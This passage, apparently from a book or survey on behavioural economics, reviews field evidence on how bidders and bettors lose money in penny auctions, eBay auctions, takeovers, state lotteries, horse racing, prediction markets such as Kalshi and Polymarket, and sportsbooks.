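Disguised losses also affect which machines people choose. In *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, Graydon, Stange and Dixon (2018) let 32 students divide 100 spins among four games. Two games returned 115% of the stakes and two returned 85%, and one game in each pair included disguised losses. Choosing between games is closer to a real gambling decision than counting wins, but the sample was small and the students could not stop before the 100 spins were over.

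Players may enjoy a slot machine's celebratory lights and music even when they know they have lost money. An experiment could test how much of the appeal depends on misunderstanding by keeping the lights and music but showing the net result of every spin in large figures. Players who wanted only the entertainment should play about as much as before.

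## Records of real auctions

Unlike most laboratory subjects, bidders on commercial websites spend their own money and can come back for months or leave for good. Some of these sites publish every bid, so economists can measure how much people lose and sometimes follow the same person from one auction to the next.

### What bidders lost at Swoopo

Swoopo, a German company that started in 2005, ran the largest penny auction site of its time and usually charged 75 cents a bid. Augenblick copied the results of 166,379 auctions from its website, covering September 2005 to June 2009. For 18,063 of them, from the spring of 2009, he also had the username behind each bid, which gave him 13.3 million bids from 129,403 users.

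He valued each prize at Amazon's price for the same item, or at the retail price Swoopo quoted if Amazon didn't sell it. In the average auction, bidders together paid 51% more than the prize was worth. Swoopo made about $26 million across all the auctions, but it lost money on slightly more than half of them. Most penny auctions end early, so this would happen even if bidders broke even on average. Swoopo made its profit on a minority of auctions that lasted a very long time.

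| Prize | Auctions | Average value | Average total paid by bidders | Share of payments lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 147,589 | $360 | $495 | 27% |
| Packs of bids | 16,603 | $182 | $495 | 63% |
| Cash | 2,187 | $419 | $1,032 | 59% |

The last column is comparable to a house edge, and even for consumer goods it is ten times the edge at roulette. The cash auctions are the clearest evidence of overbidding, because bidders know what a cash prize is worth. Their revenue averaged 204% of the prize when each auction counts equally. The dollar figures in the table imply a higher percentage because larger prizes sold at higher mark-ups.

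### Returns that fall as the auction goes on

If sunk costs cause the losses, bids should start close to fair and get steadily worse, while a taste for risk or for winning should make them a bad deal from the start. Augenblick therefore compared the rate at which auctions ended at each stage with the rate at which bidders would have broken even.

In 93% of the auctions, each bid raised the price by either 15 cents or nothing. Bids in these auctions nearly broke even at first, then lost steadily more as the auction went on. In the late stages of long auctions, a 75-cent bid returned 18 to 24 cents on average. In the other auctions, each bid raised the price by a cent, and even the first bids lost money on average. Sunk costs can't explain those early losses.

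Augenblick also estimated the three motives together and found that all of them mattered. An extra dollar spent by the bidders as a group affected bidding about as much as adding 8 cents to the value of the prize. He estimated that a typical auction had 13 to 16 active bidders, so each of them treated a dollar of their own spending roughly like an extra dollar of prize value.

That effect is too small to account for Swoopo's profits on its own. With the price fixed at zero, it raises average revenue from a $100 prize to only about $109, but Swoopo's auctions of this type took in nearly twice the prize's value. The remaining profit must come from other motives or from differences between bidders.

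Differences between bidders could also make returns fall during an auction. If some people always bid too much, the auctions they join will last longer, and the late stages will be full of such people. Returns will then look worse in those stages even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

### The same bidder after spending more

Augenblick followed individual users. Someone who had placed only a few bids in an auction had more than a 10% chance of leaving after the next one, while someone who had placed hundreds had less than a 1% chance. Some of that gap exists because stubborn people place more bids. When he compared each user only with the same user at other times, doubling the money spent lowered the chance of leaving by about 1.9 percentage points.

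Swoopo let people hand their bidding over to an automatic agent, which placed 62% of the bids. In auctions that didn't allow the agent, the effect was smaller, at about 1.3 points, but still clear, so it does not depend on people leaving a program running.

Money that users had recently spent in other auctions had at most 5% as much effect as money spent in the current one. Bidders trying to win back the day's losses would presumably count their losses from every auction, so the finding fits a reluctance to waste bids in one auction better than loss chasing across several.

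Swoopo did not assign spending at random, so users who spent more may also have wanted the item more. Someone who badly wants a camera on Tuesday will spend more on it and be slower to quit than on a day when they hardly care. Augenblick found that after breaks of more than ten minutes, users were more likely to return to an auction if they had spent more on it, but wanting the item more would produce the same pattern. He suggests that a site could settle the question by rejecting some bids at random, or by setting the fee at random after a person had bid. Experiments that do assign sunk costs at random have mostly found small effects or none, which is a reason to treat the Swoopo estimate as an upper limit.

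### Experience that few users had

The sunk-cost effect shrank as users placed more bids and was close to zero for those who had placed 30,000 to 60,000. At 75 cents each, 30,000 bids cost $22,500. Augenblick's estimates imply that the effect was still about half its original size after 300 bids, and 95% of users in the detailed data placed 285 or fewer. At least 95% of them never won an auction.

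Beginners lost about 60 cents of every 75-cent bid, while the most experienced users made a small profit. Augenblick concluded that people learn, but so slowly that the site can profit from them in the meantime.

### Risk seekers and misjudged crowds

Brennan Platt, Joseph Price and Henry Tappen argued instead that Swoopo made its profits because bidders like risk. They found that a model with a taste for risk and a separate perceived value for each item fitted the times at which Swoopo's American auctions ended. But setting a separate value for each item makes the data much easier to fit, and they did not follow individual bidders.

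A taste for long shots could explain profits even larger than Swoopo's. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas, a person would pay 75 cents for a bid with about a 0.34% chance of winning a $100 prize, an average return of only 34 cents. However, returns should then be poor from the first bid, and in most Swoopo auctions they were not. Augenblick accepts that love of risk plays some part.

Byers, Mitzenmacher and Zervas proposed that bidders underestimate how many rivals they have. This is hard to test because people come and go during an auction, so nobody knows exactly how many are taking part. Michael Caldara tested penny auctions in a laboratory in 2012 and found that larger groups brought the auctioneer higher profits, which fits this explanation.

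### Newcomers who lose and leave

A site can make money for years from the same losing customers or from a stream of new ones. In *Selling a Dollar for More Than a Dollar?*, Wang and Xu (2013) investigated which of these happened at BigDeal, an American penny auction site. They downloaded its complete bidding history and analysed 22.6 million bids by 207,069 people, from the site's opening in November 2009 to the end of April 2011.

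The typical BigDeal bidder took part in three auctions, placed 22 bids and was gone after a single day.

| Auctions entered | Share of bidders | Share of regular auctions won | Share who lost money | Group's total result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | 89.2% | 11.7% | 94.4% | −$3.56 million |
| 16 to 49 | 9.0% | 23.9% | 86.6% | −$1.24 million |
| 50 or more | 1.8% | 64.4% | 67.9% | +$0.81 million |

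People in the first group lost $19 each on average. Even without understanding the auction, they could see that they had paid for bids and received nothing, and they stopped. BigDeal's customers only had to leave, whereas laboratory subjects who kept making losing offers in the company problem had to work out a better one.

The most persistent bidders made money as a group, but two thirds of them lost money. Wang and Xu judged bidders' skill by when they bid during the 30-second countdown. Someone who waits until the last second may save the fee because another person bids first. Bidding at once can make sense as a way to discourage rivals. A bid in the middle of the countdown has neither advantage. The persistent bidders who placed fewer than 5% of their bids in the middle made about $1,170 each on average, while those who placed more than 20% there lost about $320 each.

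Skilled players typically made money from their first few auctions and then improved. Unskilled players lost $2.60 per auction at the start and $3.40 by their hundredth. Wang and Xu suggest that the unskilled players, a small group, may be gamblers, who keep playing despite steady losses.

They also dispute Augenblick's conclusion that learning is slow. The average BigDeal bidder does not make a profit until almost 200 auctions. But almost all inexperienced bidders are losing money and about to leave, and a large share of experienced ones were good from the start, so averaging the two groups creates what looks like one slow learning curve. Augenblick partly avoids this problem by comparing users with their own earlier results, but still assumes that everyone learns at the same rate.

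BigDeal's margin was only 15%, probably because losers could usually put the cost of their bids towards buying the item at its list price. Someone who had spent $800.25 on bids for an $899.99 iPad could buy one for another $99.74. This limited how much anyone could lose, and should have weakened the effect of sunk costs. BigDeal's profit on iPads was about 222% of the value of those it sold before it offered this option, and about 7% afterwards. The profit per auction fell much less, because more people bid and the site sold many more iPads.

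### Learning from several auctions at once

Gonçalves and Fonseca (2016), in *Learning through simultaneous play*, studied 403 penny auctions that a telecommunications operator ran for its subscribers in 2011. Most of the prizes were mobile phones. The average prize cost €370 in shops and brought in €1,224, mostly from bids at 50 cents each, so bidders lost about 70 cents of every euro they paid. Here too, the more bids people had already placed in an auction, the less likely they were to drop out.

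Experience in earlier auctions weakened this effect, but bidding in several auctions at once weakened it more. Gonçalves and Fonseca interpret this as learning, because someone who watches several auctions at different stages can see more quickly how they tend to develop. However, they could not assign people to one auction or several. More careful bidders may choose to spread their bids, and a person with three auctions open may find it easier to give up on one.

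### What became of the format

Swoopo's parent company filed for bankruptcy in March 2011, and BigDeal closed that August. Wang and Xu report that monthly visitors to American penny auction sites fell from 16.9 million in November 2010 to 9.2 million in October 2011. They conclude that a site can keep its profits up only by constantly finding new people who will lose money.

Augenblick was less pessimistic about the business. He measured the sites' share of worldwide internet traffic instead and found that it generally rose until 2012, despite a sharp drop after Swoopo closed. By then the market leader, QuiBids, was making an estimated $550,000 a week on $1.25 million worth of goods. Small sites struggled to compete because auctions with few bidders end quickly at low prices, so a new site loses money until it attracts enough bidders.

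Both accounts are compatible with a flow of inexperienced customers, and the sites acted as though they depended on one. Almost all of them limited how often a person could win. BigDeal's limit of ten wins in 30 days protected the site and its newcomers from the few skilled bidders. Gonçalves and Fonseca noted in 2016 that online auction companies and some traditional retailers still used the format.

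### Paying more than the price on the same screen

In ordinary auctions, losers pay nothing, but winners can still overpay. Lee and Malmendier (2007), in *The Bidder's Curse*, measured this without knowing what an item was worth to each buyer. In 2004, two professional retailers on eBay were selling new copies of a board game, Cashflow 101, for $129.95 and later $139.95. Other sellers were auctioning the same game, and a search for it showed the auctions and the fixed-price listings together. Anyone who wanted the game could have bought it immediately at the fixed price.

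Of 167 auctions, 42% ended above the fixed price, and 16% ended more than $20 above it. The retailers selling at the fixed price had better reputations than the auction sellers and usually charged less for shipping. With shipping included, 73% of auctions cost more than the fixed price. In a wider sample of 1,926 auctions of goods from electronics to perfume, 48% ended above the fixed price, and buyers overpaid by 10% on average.

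Only 17% of the bidders for Cashflow 101 ever bid more than the fixed price. But an eBay winner pays roughly the second-highest bid, so an auction ends above the fixed price if just two people overbid. If eight people bid and each has a 17% chance of being an overbidder, at least two will be overbidders in 41% of auctions, which is almost exactly the share that ended above the fixed price. Overpaying was therefore common among winners even though most bidders were fairly sensible. Experienced eBay users won at excessive prices as often as beginners did.

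Lee and Malmendier tested whether bidders had become attached to the item during the auction. Winners who overpaid had joined slightly later than other winners, and time spent as the highest bidder did not predict overbidding, so the results do not support sunk costs or escalation as explanations. Each extra row on the screen between an auction and the nearest fixed-price offer raised the odds of a bid on that auction by about 18%. Lee and Malmendier concluded that many buyers probably did not notice the fixed price, or forgot it after eBay told them they had been outbid.

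The *American Economic Review* published a comment and a reply in 2016. *The Bidder's Curse* (Schneider, 2016) argued that bidders may never have seen the fixed price, and that the effort of searching could explain the overbidding without irrationality. Schneider and Podwol's slides, *Testing for Nonstandard Behavior in Auctions in the Presence of Unobserved Demand*, show how much the wording of a search mattered. An eBay search for "Batman Begins DVD" returned 699 listings, while "Batman Begins on DVD" returned five.

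Schneider and Podwol also sold 420 new DVDs in matched pairs of auctions that differed only in the starting price. A low starting price draws more early bidders, so auction fever or escalation should raise the final price. They found no sign of either. They also questioned an earlier finding that 41% of eBay auctions for Amazon gift cards ended above the cards' face value. The typical person who overpaid bought many cards, often above face value. Repeat buyers should notice the loss, so they may have a reason for overpaying that isn't in the records.

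Malmendier (2016), in *The Bidder's Curse*, replied that Schneider's data confirmed the main findings. She accepted that neither dataset could be used to measure how much of the overbidding came from the effort of searching and how much from bias.

Freeman, Kimbrough and Reiss (2017), in *Opportunity cost, inattention and the bidder's curse*, then tested the search explanation in a laboratory. Their subjects bid for an item that they could buy afterwards at a fixed price. To learn that price before the auction, they had to give up 30 seconds of paid work. When the work paid more, fewer subjects looked up the price and more overbid. When the pay was high, winners who hadn't looked up the price still gained overall, because they earned more from the work than they lost by overbidding.

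Ignoring the fixed price can therefore be sensible, but this does not fully explain the eBay results. In the model of Freeman and colleagues, people who don't look up the fixed price sometimes pay too much and sometimes too little, and the errors cancel out on average, so the 10% average overpayment in Lee and Malmendier's wider sample needs a further explanation. Problems that Schneider and Podwol found in those data may account for some of it. For Cashflow 101, the average auction price was only 28 cents above the fixed price before shipping, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

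### Oil leases

Economists later used US government records to test whether the winner's curse hurt oil companies as much as the engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell had claimed. The records cover the bids, the wells and the oil produced, so researchers can estimate what each tract was worth. Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter found less overbidding than the engineers had suggested.

In 1988 Hendricks and Porter reported on auctions of offshore oil tracts next to a lease that already had wells. The firm that owned those wells knew more about the new tract than its rivals did. Rivals who ignored this would have lost heavily, because they would have won mainly when the neighbour knew that the tract was poor. The rivals actually broke roughly even on average, while the neighbours made good profits, as theory predicts when uninformed firms bid cautiously. With Joris Pinkse, Hendricks and Porter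 concluded in 2003 that firms bidding for tracts in unexplored areas also largely allowed for the winner's curse.

These studies cover sales before 1971, so the firms could not have learned from the engineers' article of that year. However, the profit estimates depend on assumptions about drilling costs and the discount applied to oil produced years later, so the firms may still have overbid modestly.

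### Company takeovers

A company that buys another also has to estimate a value nobody knows. Arroyabe and Hussinger (2023), in *Acquisition experience and the winner's curse in corporate acquisitions*, examined 4,646 American takeovers of listed firms between 1980 and 2020, of which 303 involved competing bidders. After allowing for both firms' size, finances and industries, they found that the price was about 69% higher when bidders competed.

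Firms that had made acquisitions before still paid more in these contests. Arroyabe and Hussinger conclude that experience does not prevent overpaying, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Experienced buyers paid an estimated 13% less than inexperienced ones in contests, with a margin of error from 35% less to 15% more. They paid 27% less in uncontested deals, which is within that range, so 303 contests are too few to show whether experience helps less when there are rivals.

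A high price is also not necessarily a mistake. Competition raises prices even among fully rational bidders, and a firm that attracts two buyers may be worth more than its accounts suggest. Arroyabe and Hussinger therefore compared how winners and the firms they had outbid did afterwards. They found no consistent evidence that winners did worse, and experienced winners did better than inexperienced ones.

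*Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2018) reached a less favourable result by comparing the share returns of winners and losers in close merger contests. The two groups' returns were almost identical in the three years before the merger, so the losers are a good guide to how the winners would have done without it. In the three years afterwards, the losers outperformed the winners by 24%. This is strong evidence that winning cost shareholders money. The winners may have paid too much, or they may have had difficulty combining the two companies, which would have hurt them at any price.

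### Beliefs and people who never bid

A record of bids shows what people did but not what they expected. Suppose someone who has already spent $60 pays 75 cents for a 0.2% chance of a $100 prize, a bid worth 20 cents on average. They might think their chance is 0.8%, they might know the true odds and pay for the excitement, or they might not want to have wasted the $60. The record would be the same in each case. Researchers can test whether people bid differently after spending more, as Augenblick did, but they would have to ask bidders what they believe about their chances.

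These records leave out people who never bid. BigDeal had 1.3 million visitors in November 2010 alone, yet only 207,069 people bid on the site in almost a year and a half. At least 84% of that month's visitors therefore never placed a bid. Some may have worked out the odds, while others may have disliked the risk or found nothing they wanted. Lee and Malmendier's 17% is a share of bidders, so it leaves out people who bought the game at the fixed price without bidding. The data on takeover contests also leave out companies that considered a bid and decided against it.

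## Records of lotteries, betting and prediction markets

Penny auction sites lost most of their customers within days, but state lotteries have kept theirs for decades on terms much worse than a casino's. Americans spent $87 billion on lottery tickets in 2019, or $679 per household, and got about 60% of it back in prizes. The house edge of about 40% was roughly fifteen times that of European roulette. Lotteries publish sales and prizes, so economists can see what ticket buyers respond to. Researchers can also work out which accounts win and lose on the betting exchanges that publish every trade.

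### What sells a lottery ticket

Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, measured how sales of the two largest American draw games, Mega Millions and Powerball, changed with the jackpot, the second prize and the price. By 2020 a ticket for either game cost $2, had about a 1 in 300 million chance of winning the jackpot and returned roughly 60 cents on average, counting every prize.

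When nobody wins the jackpot, the money rolls over to the next draw. For a given number of tickets sold, only luck decides whether somebody wins, so the size of the next jackpot also depends partly on luck. Lockwood and colleagues used this random variation in 2,035 draws between 2010 and 2020. The second prize is a fixed sum in most states, but in California, because of a court ruling, it varies with sales and also rolls over. To measure the effect of price, they compared sales before and after each game raised its ticket price from $1 to $2, allowing for the larger jackpots that came with the change.

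The table converts their estimates into changes that each improve the ticket by 10 cents on average, using the 2020 odds and ignoring shared prizes.

| Change | Effect on sales |
|---|---|
| Jackpot worth $30 million more | +19% |
| Second prize worth $1.2 million more | About zero |
| Ticket 10 cents cheaper | +5% |

Ticket buyers respond more than three times as strongly to the jackpot as to the price. Someone who cared only about average winnings would respond equally to all three changes, while someone who disliked risk would prefer the price cut, the only one certain to benefit them.

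Probability weighting can explain the response to the jackpot, but the usual formulas don't fit the response to the second prize. The chance of winning it, 1 in 12 million, is also tiny, and Tversky and Kahneman's function predicts that sales respond to the second prize even more than to the jackpot. Lockwood and colleagues got a good fit only with a formula that adds a fixed weight to the best outcome and none to the lower prizes.

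One estimate is that people give the jackpot 221 times the weight its probability justifies. Much of that figure comes from the assumption that extra dollars matter less and less to someone who has just become very rich. If every dollar of the jackpot were worth the same to the winner, the factor would be about 3.4.

Some people may ignore the second prize simply because they don't know how large it is. Billboards and news reports announce the jackpot, but a Californian who wants to know the second prize has to work it out from the previous draw. A large jackpot seems to bring extra money into lotteries, since sales of other lottery games did not fall when the jackpot rose.

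### How much of lottery spending is a mistake

Lockwood and colleagues surveyed a representative panel of Americans in 2020 to estimate how much people would spend on lotteries if they made no mistakes, and analysed 2,879 responses. They asked people how much they spent on lotteries, whether they thought they played too much, how much they expected to win back, and how much happier they thought extra money would make them. They also tested people's arithmetic and understanding of chance.

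The researchers estimated how spending varied with each answer among people who were similar in characteristics such as income, education and age. They also allowed for attitudes to risk, whether people thought playing was fun and whether they enjoyed thinking about winning. Suppose someone spends $20 a month, and people with the same errors spend 1.8 times as much as otherwise similar people without them. Lockwood and colleagues would predict that this person would spend about $11 without the errors. Adding up these predictions for everyone in the survey gives the estimate that Americans would spend 43% less if they were unbiased.

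Poor self-control, weak financial knowledge and mistakes about chance raised the estimate. People also tended to underestimate how much lotteries pay back, and correcting that error alone would have increased spending by about a tenth. Overconfidence added almost nothing. About 65% of people expected to win back exactly as much as the average player, and the others were not consistently optimistic or pessimistic when asked again a year later. This fits the idea that overconfidence matters mainly where people think skill counts.

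Lockwood and colleagues attribute the remaining 57% to other motives, such as the entertainment of playing or the pleasure of imagining a win. But this is what remains after subtracting the measured errors, so it would also include any mistake the survey failed to measure. Someone might enjoy imagining a win partly because they overestimate its chances, and the researchers would then have counted some of the effect of that mistake as enjoyment.

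The 43% could also be too high, since people who are bad at arithmetic may buy more tickets for some unrelated reason. The researchers warn that they did not measure cause and effect. People reported spending only about $47 billion a year in total, far less than actual sales. This would distort the estimate if those who made more mistakes under-reported their spending by more or less than others did.

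### After a shop sells a winning ticket

Economists Jonathan Guryan and Melissa Kearney found in Texas lottery records that in the week after a shop sold a ticket that won a large prize, its sales of that game rose by 12% to 38% compared with other shops. The earlier win had no effect on the next draw, so many customers probably bought tickets there because they believed the shop was lucky.

In a second paper, published in 2010, Guryan and Kearney found that about half of the initial increase in lottery spending in the surrounding area remained after six months, and about 40% after 18 months. They interpreted this as evidence that playing is habit-forming, because the win gave people a reason to start buying more but no good reason to continue. Some people may also have kept buying more because they still believed the shop was lucky, especially if a sign in the window reminded them of the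 win.

This is better evidence about why people come back than the fact that the same people buy tickets every week, because regular buyers might just have a stable liking for lotteries. Here, an accidental event raised spending, and much of the increase lasted afterward.

### Returns on favourites and long shots

Horse racing records show the favourite-longshot bias. At American tracks, bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer have lost about 61 cents per dollar on average, while always backing the favourite has lost about 5.5 cents. A winning $1 bet at 100 to 1 pays back $101, including the stake, so bettors would break even at those odds if one in 101 of these horses won. A return of 39 cents per dollar means only about one in 259 wins.

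Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers, who reported these figures in 2010, tested whether bettors know the true chances and like risk, or misjudge the chances. Either explanation can produce the same odds on ordinary bets on the winner, so they looked at bets that combine several outcomes, such as an exacta, which requires the bettor to name the first two horses in order.

Suppose that, after the track's cut and the bias, a 10% chance pays $8 for each dollar staked and a 1% chance pays $50. A bet that wins only if two 10% chances both win has a 1% chance overall. Bettors who know the odds and like risk should care only about the overall chance and the payout, so this bet should pay about $50, like any other 1% chance. Bettors who treat each 10% chance as 12.5%, which would justify the $8 payout, will treat the combination as 1.56% and accept a payout of $64 (1/0.0156).

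Bettors lose on average under either explanation, but they lose 50 cents per dollar under one and 36 cents under the other. Snowberg and Wolfers applied this reasoning to millions of starts at American tracks between 1992 and 2001. They found that the odds on combined bets were closer to what would be expected if bettors misjudged the chances of winning.

Their test counts against a general love of risk, but like data on lottery purchases, it can't show whether bettors overestimate small chances or know the true chances and give them too much weight. The test also treats the betting public as a single typical bettor. If people disagree about an outsider, the few who think most highly of it will bet on it even when the average opinion is right, which can also shorten its odds.

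### Five-cent contracts on Kalshi

Prediction markets let researchers measure the same bias directly. On Kalshi, an American exchange, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, such as an actor winning an Oscar, and nothing otherwise. Each trade has a buyer of "Yes" and a buyer of "No", whose prices add up to $1. A "Yes" price of 5 cents therefore implies that the event has roughly a 5% chance of happening.

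In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 prices for 46,282 contracts on the prediction market Kalshi between its opening in 2021 and April 2025. Prices predicted events fairly well and became more accurate as the events approached. But on average, people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made small profits.

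A small error in a price can produce these large percentage losses. Suppose the event behind a 5-cent "Yes" contract happens 3% of the time. The buyer loses 2 cents on average, or 40% of the stake. The person who took the other side for 95 cents gains those 2 cents, a return of about 2%. The average of the two percentages is −19%. Bürgi and colleagues can therefore report an average return of about −20% before fees even though one trader's loss is another's gain. Their average weights a 5-cent purchase and a 95-cent purchase equally, so it does not mean that traders as a group lost a fifth of their money.

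The bias also appeared in the most heavily traded contracts, so a shortage of traders does not explain it. It was weaker in the first months of 2025 than in 2024, but still present.

Traders who posted an offer and waited for someone to accept it lost 9.6% on average, while those who accepted an existing offer lost 31.5%. Someone who wants a long shot priced at about 5 cents might buy it immediately for 6 cents, or offer 4 cents and risk that nobody accepts. Buying immediately costs 50% more for the same chance of winning.

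At the time, Kalshi also charged a fee for accepting an offer, which was nearly 7% of the price of a 5-cent contract. Neither cost explains the whole bias, since people who posted offers for contracts at 10 cents or less also lost money. Those who posted offers for contracts at 50 cents or more gained 2.6%.

Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. People with the strongest opinions accept existing offers because they don't want to miss the trade. Small mistakes are therefore enough to explain the losses on cheap contracts. For example, someone who thinks a 3% chance is 6% will pay 5 cents for a contract worth 3 cents on average.

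Accepting an offer also resembles the company problem, in which the owner's agreement to sell is bad news about the company. Before paying 6 cents, a trader could ask why somebody else is willing to sell at that price. A trader who doesn't will tend to trade with people who know more. This comparison is an inference, and Bürgi and colleagues instead explain their results by differing beliefs.

### How counting changes the bias on Polymarket

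The size of the bias depends on what researchers count. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026 on Polymarket, a larger exchange. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held it until the result was known.

| What gets equal weight | Purchases below 10 cents | Purchases at 90 cents or more |
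|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Each event, with its contracts combined | +4.1% | Small gain |

An event can have many contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Suppose one event has 20 long shots at 5 cents, all of which lose, and another has only one, also at 5 cents, which wins and pays $1. The average return is about −5% if the 21 contracts count equally, but +900% if the two events do. A few winning long shots can therefore change the sign of an average. The loss of 19.3% per dollar is also uncertain enough that it could be due to chance.

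The first row is the natural measure for the typical dollar spent, but results differed widely between subjects. Cheap contracts lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but made money in sports, so a long shot is not always a bad bet.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also followed accounts over time. The tenth of accounts that had most favoured long shots in the past made 26.6% of all purchases below 10 cents in the following month, so the habit lasts. These accounts did no worse per dollar than other buyers of cheap contracts. Long shots lost money at every level of experience, so inexperienced accounts did not cause the bias by themselves. This suggests that practice does not teach people to avoid overpriced long shots.

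### Who wins on prediction markets

Traders on an exchange such as Polymarket bet against each other, not against the house as in a casino, so before fees every dollar one trader loses goes to another. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) used the same 588 million trades and found that the most successful 1% of winning accounts took 76.5% of all profits. About 40% of users made a profit, according to an interview with three of the researchers in Investments & Wealth Review (*Predictably Unprofitable*, 2026), so those top accounts are about 0.4% of all users.

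Winners mostly posted offers, while losers mostly accepted them. But according to Investments & Wealth Review, the accounts with the largest losses also posted offers, so posting them does not guarantee a profit. Traders who won one month were only modestly more likely to win the next, and Akey and colleagues caution that this may be because unsuccessful traders tend to leave the site.

The exact shares have changed as the data have grown. Edelstein (2026) described an earlier version of the same research, which covered 70 million trades up to October 2025. In that version, 70.8% of users were losing money and the top 1% had 84% of the gains. In both versions, a small minority of accounts took most of the gains.

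A different team found stronger evidence of lasting skill. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram summarises the team's study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of accounts made persistent profits and were responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the correct outcome. Their profits came from the losses of the majority.

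The team also tried to separate skill from luck by comparing the accounts with the largest profits with 10,000 simulations in which chance decided the results of their trades. According to The Jerusalem Post, only 12% of these big winners did better than luck would explain. About 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events, while 44% of the accounts classified as skilled qualified as skilled again. A trader who has made a large profit therefore has good reason to doubt that it came from skill, but may still find the profit more convincing than a statistical test.

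A study of Kalshi's election markets, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), reports results by how often people traded.

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of money traded | Result per dollar traded, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
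| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The apparent learning in the table may be due to many unsuccessful traders leaving, as at BigDeal. The percentages also exaggerate the difference because they are shares of the total amount traded. Someone who trades the same $100 ten times and ends up with $90 has lost 10% of their money but only 1% of the amount traded.

People who trade once on an election may not be trying to make money. Researchers liken a single trade to a vote cast with money. For these people, betting a few dollars on a hopeless candidate may be more like buying a campaign badge than making a bad investment.

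### The typical account and the average dollar

Given these losses, it looks surprising that the typical Polymarket account roughly broke even. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026 and found that the typical one placed 46 trades and lost less than $2.

Pew's figures are consistent with the others. About 56% of the accounts lost money and 44% made money, which is close to the 40% of winners that Investments & Wealth Review reports for the whole site. The typical account is the median one, and most accounts near the median risked little. Pew found that 58% gained or lost less than $100, 9% lost more than $1,000 and 7% gained more than $1,000.

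These figures imply that a small number of accounts win or lose most of the money, while the typical account can come close to breaking even. For every 100 accounts, the nine with the largest losses lost at least $9,000 in total, and the seven with the largest gains made at least $7,000. If the 58 in the middle gained or lost $50 each on average, their gains and losses would add up to only $2,900.

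Results also depend on which accounts a study includes and how long it runs. Pew sampled people who had recently traded on ten popular events, so it probably missed many who had tried the site once and left. In a longer study, small disadvantages have more time to add up. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* describes a Bloomberg analysis of 2 million accounts active since the start of 2025. Almost half had gained or lost less than $10, but over 100,000 had lost at least $1,000.

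In Pew's sample, even the 11% of accounts with at least 1,000 trades typically lost money, about $140 over the six weeks. A third of them lost more than $1,000, and 27% gained more than $1,000. Some of these accounts may be run by software, and one person can run several.

Profits were similarly concentrated in Polymarket betting on the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* reports that more than half of the accounts lost money and the top 1% took 91% of the profits.

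### Who pays for sportsbooks

Sportsbooks set their own prices and keep what their customers lose, but their revenue is also concentrated. *Damning Analysis Finds That Sports Betting Platforms Are Making Almost All Their…* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a November 2026 analysis by Bloomberg, which found that the least active two thirds of American online bettors provided 2.7% of estimated revenue. The most active third provided the other 97.3%, or about 70 times as much per customer.

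The headline attributes this revenue to problem gamblers, but Bloomberg measured only how active people were, and someone who bets $50 every weekend and can easily afford it would count as active. Any business with a few very keen customers will get much of its revenue from them. In Lockwood and colleagues' survey, the top tenth of lottery players accounted for 56% of spending. To identify problem gambling, researchers would need to know whether people's betting was harming them, for instance through debt or failed attempts to stop.

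Most bettors lost about 39 cents of each dollar they deposited, and the top 1% of depositors lost about 78 cents. These losses are much higher than the sportsbook's hold, the roughly 10% of stakes it keeps, because bettors often stake the same deposit several times. If someone repeatedly bets their whole balance and the sportsbook keeps 10% each time, a $100 deposit shrinks to $90, then $81, then $72.90.

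| Times the balance is staked | Average amount left |
|---|---|
| 1 | $90 |
| 3 | $73 |
| 5 | $59 |
| 14 | $23 |

A customer who bets their balance five times over loses about the same share of it as most bettors did, and one who bets it 14 times over loses about the same share as the top 1% did. The heaviest depositors could therefore lose twice as large a share of their money without picking worse bets, although they may also bet on more parlays. The hold, which is the share of wagers the sportsbook keeps, understates the likely loss on a deposit for anyone who keeps betting their winnings.

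Tupikova (2026), in *Bank of America*, uses payment records and reports a smaller loss. The bank's customers got back 75 cents for every dollar they paid into betting apps, and their total withdrawals were below their deposits in all seven months covered. The records cover only this bank's customers, and a few people withdrawing large wins can raise the total, so the typical bettor's loss may differ.

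### Coming back after a loss

These records show that people as a group keep depositing money while losing it. They also show individual habits, such as repeatedly buying long shots on Polymarket. It is harder to tell from them whether losses themselves bring people back, because regular bettors lose often and would have returned anyway.

Comparing the same customer's behavior after winning and losing days removes some of this problem, but the choice of measure matters. Suppose two customers each start with $50 and stake $50 every Saturday. One wins and has $95 in the account, and the other has nothing left. The next Saturday the loser deposits $50 and the winner deposits nothing, though both bet $50. A researcher looking at deposits would see an increase after losses and might call it loss chasing. Researchers should look at stakes instead, and also allow for the larger balance a winner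 can bet without a new deposit.

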